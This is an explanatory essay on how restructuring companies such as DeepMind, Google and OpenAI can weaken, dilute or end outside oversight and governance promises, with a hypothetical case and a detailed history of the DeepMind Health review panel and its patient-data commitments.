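# How restructuring an AI company affects outside oversight and its governance commitments

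## What restructuring is and whom a company's promises bind

Companies that build AI systems or hold health records often promise that outsiders will be able to check or restrain them. Some set up a review panel. Others limit what they may do with a hospital's data, give a nonprofit or a trust power over the board, or write a public benefit into their founding documents. A governance commitment is a promise about how managers will run a company or who will check them. External oversight is scrutiny or control by people who neither report to the company nor depend on it for their positions.

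Restructuring is any change in which legal entity does the work, who owns that entity, or what its governing documents contain. Companies restructure for ordinary reasons, such as raising money or selling a failing business, but this can weaken or end external oversight, sometimes without legally breaking any promise. Later sections cover DeepMind, 23andMe, Fitbit, xAI, Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) recounts how OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" hybrid to a public benefit corporation. It finds that the leading AI companies, despite their different legal structures, all settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. A company's legal form determines what outsiders can do about such decisions, whether or not the paper is right about motives.

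### Separate persons, separate promises

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A company known by a single brand is usually a group, in which a parent company owns the shares of several subsidiaries, each a legal person with its own debts, contracts and directors. In the United States, a parent is generally not liable for what its subsidiaries do. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States*, a guide to parent liability, a claimant seeking an exception must show that the subsidiary was the parent's agent or alter ego. A parent can also become liable through its own involvement. The Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998) welcomed the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bestfoods* that a parent involved in operating a subsidiary's polluting facility may be liable for the pollution. Both exceptions depend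 on the facts of each case, so a customer cannot count on them when it signs a contract.

The same logic applies to contracts. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". An employee had agreed with a restaurant chain to take disputes to private arbitration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, had not agreed to this, so the Court let it sue on his behalf. Two parties therefore cannot bargain away a right that a third party holds under statute.

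A board of directors governs a corporation and oversees its managers. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who have fiduciary duties to act with care and to put the interests of the corporation and its shareholders before their own. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must therefore manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. A company's founding legal document is its charter, or certificate of incorporation, which the company can amend with the votes that the charter and the statute require.

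A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) explains that its directors owe their duties to its purposes, and that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The directors owe no duty to people just because the company is meant to benefit them. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

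The balancing duty gives directors considerable room in a sale. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports a July 2026 ruling that PBC directors who sell control do not have to seek only the best price, unlike directors of an ordinary corporation. The court dismissed the shareholders' claims. A PBC board may therefore prefer a buyer who will keep a commitment, but it does not have to, provided it is informed and disinterested.

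### Six kinds of restructuring

Commitments take four main forms: contracts, public statements, charter terms and regulators' orders. Public statements have the least legal force. A press release announcing a review panel normally gives nobody a legal claim, although statements to consumers about their data are a partial exception. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, warned both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the deal. If the promises were broken, both companies could be violating the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and Facebook might also be violating an existing FTC order.

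*Keeping Promises*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes FTC staff as saying that a buyer must either handle data as the seller promised or get permission from the people who received the promise. *FTC Cautions on Use of Consumer Data Following Business Acquisitions*, from Smith, Gambrell & Russell, reports that where a seller had promised "never" to share data with third parties, the FTC took the word literally even after an acquisition. These are an enforcement agency's positions on consumer data, and none of them concerned a promise to keep a review panel.

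In a **transfer of a business to the parent**, the subsidiary hands over its staff, software, data and customers and often survives as a shell. Its contracts move only if they already allow the subsidiary to assign them or if the customer agrees to a novation, which replaces one party to a contract with another by everyone's consent. A customer that depends on the service has little reason to refuse. The charter and the subsidiary's public statements stay with the shell, except for promises to consumers about their data. A regulator's order may bind the company that receives the assets. Wyrick Robbins' *Buyers Beware* describes an FTC order that bound PlanetArt, an outside buyer that acquired the assets of the online retailer CafePress well after the events in the complaint. The order also covers PlanetArt's other businesses.

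A **sale of shares** changes a company's owner but not the legal entity. Its contracts, statements, charter terms and orders remain in place, though some contracts let the other party leave on a change of control, meaning a transaction after which a different person or company can choose the directors. JD Supra's *FTC Letter is a Reminder for All M&A Deals* notes that there is arguably no disclosure of data to a third party, because the same entity still holds it. But the new owner now votes the shares and can start changing the charter the next day.

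In a **merger**, two companies become one. Contracts generally stay in force, because under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, all debts, liabilities and duties attach to the surviving company as if it had contracted them itself. Duties under a regulator's order should pass the same way, but a merger does not make a public statement binding if it wasn't already. Charter terms are much less secure, since the parties may replace the survivor's whole charter in the merger agreement. Usually, each company's board and a majority of its outstanding voting stock must approve the merger. However, a parent that holds at least 90% of each voting class of a subsidiary can absorb it by a resolution of the parent's own board, taking on its obligations. The merger rules do not authorize a merger that would cause a charitable nonstock corporation to lose its charitable status, and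 the Delaware Code bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC.

A **charter amendment** changes a company's rules but not the entity or its owner. Contracts, regulators' orders and public statements all carry over, though a statement that describes the old charter is now out of date. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. If the change would harm the powers of one class of shares, holders of that class also vote separately. If the charter requires a higher vote for some action, removing that requirement takes the same higher vote. Making a rule harder to change in this way is called entrenchment.

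These protections have gaps. The merger statute has no class vote like the one for charter amendments, so a class can lose its powers in a merger unless the charter protects it there too. The governing body of a nonstock corporation, the usual form for a nonprofit, can amend the charter by itself unless the charter gives members a vote. Since 2020, companies have also been able to drop PBC status without the supermajority vote that Delaware used to require, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains.

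A **sale in insolvency** takes place under a court's supervision, to pay creditors. The buyer typically picks the assets it wants, including data, and leaves unwanted contracts, the charter and any panel with the failed company. Whether public statements or regulators' orders bind the buyer depends on their wording, the terms of the sale and who objects. The electronics chain RadioShack had promised not to sell or rent customer data, but when it went bankrupt in February 2015, its 117 million customer records went up for auction. ZwillGen, a law firm, recounts that a coalition of state attorneys general negotiated to limit the sale. Crowell & Moring's *Business Transitions and Personal Information* reports that the FTC did not insist on a ban but recommended that RadioShack not sell the records separately from other assets, that the buyer be in a similar business and adopt RadioShack's privacy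 policy, and that customers consent to any material change in how their data was used.

**Hiring away the staff** changes none of the company's legal relationships. The old company keeps its contracts, charter, statements and orders but loses the people who did the work those commitments governed, and the new employer has made no such commitments. Even a threat by staff to leave can be enough to reverse a board's decision. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

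### One promise and one panel

Suppose a company called Tarn analyses patient records for a hospital. Its parent company, Greyfell, owns all its shares. Tarn has promised the hospital by contract that the records will never reach Greyfell. Tarn's charter also provides for a panel of five outsiders who may inspect its work and publish what they find, but may not veto anything.

Restructuring can affect such a panel's oversight in three ways. It weakens oversight when the same panel continues with less power or information. It dilutes oversight when the panel's votes or remit become a smaller part of a larger whole. It ends oversight when nobody outside the company still checks the work, even if the panel formally exists.

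A separate question is whether Tarn has broken its promise to the hospital or the promise has lapsed. If Tarn does what the promise forbids, it breaks the promise and the hospital has a claim. The promise lapses when it stops applying to the records or the work, either because the business has moved to somebody who never made the promise or because the promise's terms no longer fit the facts. The hospital may then have lost just as much but have nobody to sue. The table does not cover health-privacy law, which may impose other duties.

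| Restructuring | The promise about records | The panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the business to Greyfell | Tarn breaks it by handing over the records, unless the hospital has agreed to new terms | Still in Tarn's charter, with an empty company to inspect | Promise broken or given up by consent; oversight ended |
| Sale of Tarn's shares | Still binds Tarn. The words "its parent" would cover the new owner; the name "Greyfell" would not | Continues, but the new owner moves the engineers to a company the panel cannot visit | Promise kept, or lapsed through its wording; oversight weakened |
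| Merger of Tarn into Greyfell | Passes to Greyfell, which now has a duty to keep the records from itself | Goes with Tarn's charter; its members get five of the twenty seats on a group council | Promise broken or empty, depending on how a court reads it; oversight diluted |
| Charter amendment | Unchanged | Greyfell uses its votes to remove the panel's right to publish | Promise kept; oversight weakened |
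| Sale in insolvency | An unrelated buyer takes the records. Tarn has kept its word, and the buyer may sell them on to Greyfell | Stays with the failed company | Promise lapsed; oversight ended |
| Greyfell hires Tarn's staff | Still binds Tarn, but the hospital follows the staff and signs a new contract without it | Still in Tarn's charter, with nobody at work to inspect | Promise lapsed for new records; oversight ended |

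Only the transfer to Greyfell is a clear breach, and there the hospital's claim is against a shell company that may have no money. In the merger, the hospital's position is excellent on paper because the duty now binds the company it was meant to keep out, but that company already has the records. A court could treat the merger itself as the forbidden disclosure, or it could decide that the promise no longer forbids anything. The contract could have avoided this uncertainty by saying what should happen to the records in a merger.

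### The central argument

The example suggests a general argument:

1. A commitment binds an entity.
2. Restructuring changes the entity, its owner or its rules.
3. The people who decide on a restructuring are often the people whom the commitment restrains.
4. So a commitment lasts only if an outsider holds a right that the restructuring cannot remove.

So far, most of what AI companies promise about their own governance binds only the entity that made the promise. Some obligations do follow the data or the work to whoever takes it over. Duties pass to the survivor of a merger, and the FTC's order in the CafePress case reached a buyer of assets. If courts and regulators treated every promise of oversight as the FTC treated WhatsApp's privacy promises, governance commitments would also carry over, but the examples so far concern consumer data and pollution.

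Restructuring by definition changes an entity, its owner or its rules, but the change need not affect the company's commitments. For example, the Delaware Code allows a company to place a new holding company above itself without a shareholder vote, provided that the holding company has the same directors and essentially the same charter, and that its shareholders keep their votes over major acts of the old company. If most restructurings came with conditions like these, they would not harm the companies' commitments.

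Greyfell clearly fits the premise about who decides, because it holds every vote in Tarn and Tarn's directors must serve its interests. The premise would fail if someone else had the final say, such as a class of shareholders with its own vote, a bankruptcy judge or a regulator. The OpenAI episode of 2023 complicates the premise in another way, because the pressure came from employees and from Microsoft, a supplier as well as an investor. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have large stakes in future profits. The premise should probably include people who stand to gain from loosening a commitment, whether or not the commitment formally restrains them.

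The conclusion is too strong. Owners may keep a commitment out of conviction, or because they fear losing staff or reputation, and then it lasts without an outsider's help. A commitment that survived a restructuring against the owners' wishes, when no outsider could enforce it, would be better evidence against the argument than one they chose to keep. The premises support a narrower conclusion, that without an outsider who can enforce the commitment, nobody can rely on it once the owners want to drop it.

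The federal agency in the *Waffle House* case had the kind of right needed, because its power to sue came from statute and no agreement between employer and employee could remove it. The hospital's contract is less secure. It survives a sale of shares and a merger but is of little use once the staff have left. Tarn's panel can publish, but it has no standing (the legal right to bring a claim before a court), and Greyfell can vote to remove it from the charter.

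## Review panels that a company sets up for itself

A company-created review panel is a group of outsiders whom a company invites to examine its work. The company usually picks the first members, pays the costs and decides how much they may see. Panel members normally have no statutory powers and no vote on the company's decisions, but they can ask questions, give advice and, if their terms allow it, publish what they find. A regulator, by contrast, has statutory powers to demand documents and order changes without the company's agreement, and the company cannot abolish it. An auditor answers a fixed set of questions for a client under contract, and either side can sue for breach. A board committee consists of directors, who owe the company fiduciary duties and vote on its decisions.

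A review panel that a company sets up for itself is a borderline case of external oversight. Its members do not report to the company's managers, but they may depend on the company for their seats. How much this matters depends on who appoints and pays them and whether they can publish without permission. The DeepMind Health panel is a useful test case because it had unusual freedom and published an account of its terms.

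### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In July 2015 it began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), and together they developed Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. When DeepMind created its health division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016, it also announced a panel of independent reviewers. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert, the panel's first chair, recalls that the company expected criticism because people worried about Google getting even more data.

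DeepMind (2017) later wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". This overstates how early the invitation came. *New Scientist* published a critical article about the Royal Free project in April 2016, two months after the announcement, and Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* puts the request to the reviewers in June.

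The nine original members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel were Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Eileen Burbidge, Richard Horton, Julian Huppert, Donal O'Donoghue, Matthew Taylor and John Tooke. Huppert was a former member of parliament and Burbidge a venture capitalist. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who ran its applied work, chose all nine for one-year terms, and they elected Huppert as chair. In its first annual report (2017), the panel called this method of selection "ad hoc" and asked for a more formal one.

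The terms were otherwise generous. DeepMind Health did not pay the reviewers, but it gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They chose their own topics, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. Suleyman wrote in that report that a "simple pledge" had replaced the usual nondisclosure agreements, although the company's lawyers had needed some persuading. Under the agreement, the reviewers could speak to the press whenever they wished.

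DeepMind Health's reviewers had no power to stop a project or make the company follow a recommendation. They also had no role in reviewing the hospitals and could not see confidential patient data. The lack of confidentiality rules further limited what they could learn. Huppert writes that they had a right to be told what was happening inside DeepMind Health, but could not hear about matters at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, where others required nondisclosure agreements. Those matters would presumably have included a plan to reorganise the group.

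The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind Health agreed to the higher figure. A security firm, First Base Technologies, examined the app, its connections to other systems, the servers and the data centre. It found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one medium, and the panel published its reports. When Huppert asked Microsoft Health whether it would accept a similar audit, it told him it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure. The panel also found specialists through the medical royal colleges to judge whether three of the projects were clinically useful, and hired an ergonomics consultancy, Hu-Tech, to study the app in use.

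The most contentious work was a legal opinion on the Royal Free's transfer of identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind in late 2015 to test Streams. Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve advised the panel that DeepMind Health had been only a "data processor", acting on the hospital's behalf, and that he had found no evidence that it had broken its agreements or breached confidence. Days before the panel published this, the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The two conclusions are compatible because the hospital was the "data controller", which is legally responsible for how the data is used. But the panel declined to comment further on the transfer because the hospital was outside its remit.

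medConfidential, a health privacy group, accused the reviewers of avoiding criticism by not looking at "all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". That is too harsh, since the panel had criticised the vagueness of the original agreement and the company's weak efforts to engage the public. But it is true that the panel left the project's most serious failure to the regulator. The reviewers' expertise was also uneven. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reports that they did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. Others were more positive. Nicola Perrin, the head of Understanding Patient Data, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had "not been afraid to ask critical questions".

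### The warning in 2018

The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out twelve principles for health technology companies, including transparency, reasonable profit and the promotion of competition. DeepMind Health agreed that the panel would judge it against these principles every year.

The panel also warned that DeepMind Health could come to hold "excessive monopoly power". It worried that hospitals might become locked into the company's systems and have to stay even when this no longer made financial or clinical sense. It thought this could happen "even apart from" the company's links with Alphabet. A Financial Times article, which the business information association BIIA reposted, made the warning sound more like an accusation, describing a fear that DeepMind would use its access to data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet. The panel did not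 object to profit as such. In Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), Huppert welcomed the company's plan to charge the NHS because he wanted the work to be sustainable. He also wanted the NHS to know the pricing model before it became dependent on a system it could not afford.

In the 2018 report, the reviewers also asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. Much of their attention was on steps that went further than the law required, and they asked, "could this all be ended?" They recommended finding ways to make public commitments reliable after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners, even where the commitments were not legally binding. Huppert told Bloomberg that Suleyman's assurances needed a binding, public form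 so that people could be certain they would still hold after Suleyman left the company.

Dominic King, the division's clinical lead, replied the same day in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He promised more clarity about the legal agreements with hospitals, further work on the business model and wider user testing. He made no commitment to entrench the division's separation from Alphabet, so his answer on reliability covered only commitments already backed by contracts.

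By this time the panel's terms had changed. The reviewers had asked for payment because the workload was too heavy for volunteers. DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS (DeepMind Health, *Independent Reviewers*, 2017). For nine people this comes to about £55,000, more than the panel's original budget. Under the new terms, the chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond.

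The panel accepted all of this. Suleyman had picked every original member, so the company already controlled appointments in practice, but the payments and the notice period were new. They made the panel somewhat more dependent on the company months before anyone announced a restructuring, though they did not prevent the reviewers from publishing criticism.

### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-authors Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The move transferred a business from DeepMind to its parent company. The team would stay in London under King and keep working with its NHS partners. The announcement did not mention DeepMind's review panel.

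According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts*, a company spokesperson told reporters that the panel was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity". Because the division was now joining a global effort, the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". Critics were mainly angry about DeepMind's promise to keep patient data apart from Google. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, said she had always considered that promise "meaningless without a contractual back-up". The panel had the same weakness, since nobody outside the company had a contractual right to keep it in existence. Huppert, who was no longer chair, was calmer and said the hospitals would keep strict control of their data.

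The company's explanation is not very convincing. The team was staying in London under the same clinical lead, and its hospital partners were British. Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* names the hospital's new partner as Google Health UK. The panel had written in 2018 that its principles "should apply across the world". If Google thought the panel's remit was too narrow, it could have widened the remit or kept the panel for the British work.

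Huppert writes that DeepMind Health's research went back to the main part of DeepMind, while the applied work went to Google Health, and that neither has used an equivalent of the panel. It is even harder to explain why DeepMind dropped independent review of its own health research, because it was still a London company and the argument about a global effort did not apply.

Disagreements may have contributed to the panel's end. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel after disputes about its effectiveness. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* summarises the Journal's account. Members reportedly had doubts about how much information they were getting, how much weight their advice carried and how independent DeepMind could remain from Google. Google had talked in 2018 about restructuring the panel. The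 report is plausible, because the panel had publicly raised the question of independence and Huppert later described the limits on information. But Huppert attributes the panel's end to the reorganisation and does not mention a quarrel.

DeepMind Health also appears to have expected the panel to continue. In mid-2018 it had just agreed to yearly assessments, and three new reviewers had recently been appointed to replace departing ones. It would have had little reason to do this if it was planning to get rid of a troublesome panel. Perhaps DeepMind Health wanted to keep the panel and Google did not. If so, the restructuring was a cause of the closure, because it gave the decision to people who had not created the panel and had made no promises to it. If DeepMind Health's leaders had already decided to close the panel, the restructuring only gave them an opportunity to do so.

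Internal messages about the panel's future from before the decision to move would settle much of this, as would the proposals for a restructured group if they showed who had rejected them and why. On the public evidence, the restructuring seems most likely to have led to the panel's end, though the panel could have continued after it.

Other safeguards fared better in the same reorganisation. BBC's *Google accused of 'trust demolition' over health app* reports that the Information Commissioner expected the measures in its audit to "remain in place" after the move. The hospitals had contracts, and Google had to seek their agreement to new ones. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reports that five trusts signed and one declined. No statute or contract gave the panel a say in the transfer.

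### Three other attempts at Google

DeepMind's founders sought protection from Google before it bought the company in 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that the two companies signed in 2013. According to 9to5Google's summary, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning an AI system with broadly human-level abilities or better.

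This board was formally much stronger than the health panel because it had a contract behind it and the power to make decisions. But it was unclear whether it provided external oversight. Futurism, which summarised the same article, reported that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. If so, it would have protected the founders against Google without giving outsiders control over either. Enforcement was also uncertain because, after the sale, Google owned the other party to the agreement. Neither company published the board's membership, so outsiders could not check whether it was working.

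Using powerful outsiders also caused problems. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there, according to *Book review*, a review of the book. Both men became early backers of OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Hassabis was angry about how they had used what they heard. The health panel handled this risk better by requiring each member to publish a declaration of interests.

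DeepMind's leaders then tried to change the company's legal structure. Mallaby recounts that in late 2015 they began discussing with Alphabet a governing board of three DeepMind representatives, three Alphabet representatives and three independent members, so neither company would have had a majority on its own. The founders called their proposed structure a "global interest company" and prepared to leave if necessary, with a commitment of $1 billion from Hoffman. In mid-2017 Suleyman announced a spin-out to the whole staff, but weeks later Google sent the proposal back with many changes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended without an agreement.

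This restructuring would have strengthened oversight, but it failed because it needed the owner's consent. When the health panel's members asked in 2018 how DeepMind Health could entrench its separation from Alphabet, DeepMind's leaders had already spent years trying to get something similar for the whole company.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council collapsed without any restructuring, which makes it a useful comparison. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* gives the dates. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology and public policy, resigned from it on 30 March. On 1 April, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her comments about transgender people and immigration.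 Google ended the council on 4 April. Piper's (2019) *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* reports that the council was meant to have eight members and meet four times that year.

Google's ownership and legal structure stayed the same throughout those nine days, so a company-created panel can fail without a restructuring. But the council's closure does not show what would have happened to the health panel without one. The council ended because of a public dispute about its membership before it had produced any work, whereas the health panel had operated for two and a half years. Both were vulnerable because the company could close them whenever it wanted.

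### Was the panel worthless?

Critics often dismiss such panels as "ethics washing", meaning a display of concern that changes nothing. But Joanna Bryson, a member of Google's 2019 council, said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she did not think its members were there "just to have a poster on a wall". Google closed the council before anyone could find out whether she was right. The DeepMind Health panel left more evidence about whether such panels change anything.

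Some of the panel's effects are easy to trace. In 2017 Hu-Tech recommended that Streams warn users when they lost their signal, and it recommended further work on a button that showed clinicians the question "Will you see this person?" By the 2018 report, DeepMind Health had developed the warning and replaced the button, which reviewers had considered ambiguous, with three clearer options. The company might have made these changes anyway, but they closely match the recommendations, which suggests that the panel had an influence.

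The panel had a larger effect on public engagement. In 2017 the reviewers criticised the lack of work in this area. A year later they described it as the part of DeepMind Health that had changed most, with a patient user group and a series of public events. They still found faults, such as the company's practice of paying participants in shopping vouchers, which they thought put the poorest at a disadvantage. On the panel's advice, DeepMind Health also adopted a policy of publishing all its NHS contracts, which it had already begun to do.

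The panel was sometimes too easily satisfied. In 2018 it wrote that the company had "dealt with" the previous year's security problems and that a new audit was unnecessary. But the company's reply, printed on the same page, listed several fixes as still only planned, including one that depended on changes to other people's software. None of the original faults was serious, but an auditor would normally confirm a fix before closing the matter.

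The panel had much less success with questions about the parent company. The reviewers found that communication about the relationship with Google was as poor in 2018 as in 2017. The company had still not explained its business model, and it did not follow the advice to entrench its commitments. These were the changes that would have restricted Alphabet or publicly committed it to something. DeepMind Health could redesign a button on its own, but it probably needed Alphabet's agreement to limit Alphabet's powers.

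The panel therefore had some value, at least for the app and for what the public learned about it. Few companies have let outsiders publish a security audit of their medical software. Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag" and concedes that the panel failed to show that the company was trustworthy. He thinks it needed more time and a higher profile, and he asks why the public should have accepted its members as their representatives. One response to the first report suggested an open application process for new members, but the company kept the final say.

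Few of the improvements were protected after the transfer. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. The changes to Streams lasted only as long as the app. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* records that the trust stopped using Streams at the end of July 2021, after Google Health said it planned to retire the app.

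## Promises about health data when the holder changes

The reorganisation that ended DeepMind's review panel also moved patient records from DeepMind to Google. DeepMind had publicly promised to keep these records separate from Google, and it had signed contracts with the hospitals that supplied them. The hospitals agreed to transfer the contracts to Google, but a dispute arose over what the public promise had meant.

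Four kinds of protection can cover health data. A **privacy statement** to customers or the public is enforced mainly through consumer-protection law, and the company can usually change it for the future. A **contract with a hospital** does not include patients as parties, so the hospital can agree to change it without asking them. A **statutory duty** applies to a role rather than a named company. Under British and European data protection law, for example, whoever processes records for a hospital must follow the hospital's instructions, and a new processor has that duty from its first day. A **regulator's condition**, which an authority attaches to its approval of a deal, binds the company that accepts it, and customers and business partners cannot waive it.

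### DeepMind's contracts move to Google

DeepMind made its promise several times in slightly different words. When it launched DeepMind Health in 2016, the company promised to store patient data only in the UK and not to link it to Google accounts or services, according to Digital Health's *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech*. The same year, Suleyman said that patient data would at no stage be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free*. By 2018 the division's website had a shorter version, "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services".

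The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel quoted that last sentence in June 2018 and asked whether anyone could rely on it. The reviewers noted that DeepMind's breast-screening project would use a Google cloud service, which some people might think already broke the promise. They had no objection to the service, which they considered very secure, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team was joining Google.

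The first of the contracts was with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, and the Royal Free signed it on 30 September 2015, Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports. It covered about 1.6 million partial records of people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled against the hospital over these records in 2017. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test, and that they would not reasonably have expected it. Patients also had no chance to opt out, according to ICO's *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*.

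The ICO asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to a regulator, though it could have fined the hospital up to £500,000. The undertaking required the hospital to establish a legal basis for the project, set out how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy, and commission an audit that the ICO could publish. All these duties fell on the hospital, so a later change of supplier could not remove them.

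By the time of the ruling, DeepMind and the Royal Free had replaced their 2015 agreement with a 2016 contract. Suleyman and King (2017) conceded in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the original could have been much more detailed, and they described the new contract as far more comprehensive. *Key Q&A for media*, a briefing prepared for the contract's announcement, estimates that it covered around 2 million records. DeepMind could use the records only to get information to a nurse or doctor, and had to return or destroy them by 2021 unless the two sides extended the agreement. Limits like these restrict what a supplier does with the data, whoever the supplier is.

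Google had to renegotiate the contracts, which Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google with some NHS partnerships* gives as one reason for delays in the move. The transfer took until September 2019, ten months after the announcement. King, who led the team throughout, wrote in DeepMind (2019) that the hospitals had given their "full consent and cooperation" and had been free to end their partnerships.

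Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) lists the five trusts that agreed: Royal Free London, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals. Taunton and Somerset described the change as a novation of its contract, which had two years left, from DeepMind Technologies to Google Health UK. The trust had already stopped using Streams after a pilot in 2018 but wanted to continue the relationship.

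Only Yeovil District Hospital declined. It gave up a five-year contract because it had concluded it did not need the app, and it remained an "anchor partner" of Google Health. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether hospitals objected to Google. Royal Free and Imperial, the two trusts still using Streams, both signed, as one would expect of customers that depend on a service.

Data protection law continued to apply throughout. The ICO reported in its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) that the Royal Free had completed its undertaking and that it had no outstanding concerns about the current use of data in Streams. The regulator also told the hospitals that, before the move, they needed proper legal documents with Google Health and had to record what steps, such as audits and reports, they had taken to reduce risks beyond relying on the contract and Google's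 own legal duties.

The ICO was less satisfied with the audit's argument that the hospital could meet its common-law duty of confidence during testing if the clinicians' consciences were clear. It replied that the duty is generally thought to depend on what patients expect. But confidentiality law was outside the ICO's powers, so it could only promise to work with other bodies on guidance.

### Did DeepMind break its promise?

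Powles, the legal researcher who had called the promise meaningless without a contract, thought DeepMind had plainly broken it. She told The Verge (2018) that DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google, and that "making this about semantics is a sleight of hand."

The wording supports her. Suleyman had ruled out any association with Google "products", and from September 2019 Streams was a Google product run by Google staff. The Royal Free also announced that it would move the app to Google Cloud, partly to extend Streams to Barnet Hospital. Google Cloud is a Google service in any ordinary sense of the word. While DeepMind still ran the app, Royal Free London had assured the public that the data had "never been shared with any Google services, products or ads". After the move, it would have struggled to repeat that sentence without explaining what it meant by a service.

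DeepMind answered that the hospitals were still in charge. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that patient data remained under the partners' "strict control", and a spokesperson told The Verge that the same contracts, audits and data protection law applied as before. On this view, the promise was about mixing data, meaning that Google would not attach a patient's blood test to their Gmail account or use it to sell advertising. Google said it would continue to ring-fence the data, according to Business Standard's *Data protection advocates cry foul as Google takes over health records*. The critics quoted there worried that Google might later combine the records with its other services, but did not accuse it of having done so.

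DeepMind's answer relies on hospitals' control of their records, which does not guarantee the separation from Google that DeepMind had promised. A hospital in full control of its records can decide to connect them to a Google service, as the Royal Free did when it chose Google Cloud.

The hospitals' consent is a stronger defence. The hospitals had the legal authority to decide who processed their records, and five of them used it after months of discussion. Their consent could change a contract between a hospital and its supplier, but DeepMind had made its promise to the public, and nobody asked the patients. In the United States, FTC staff expect a buyer to get permission from the people who received the promise, and by that standard the hospitals' consent was not enough.

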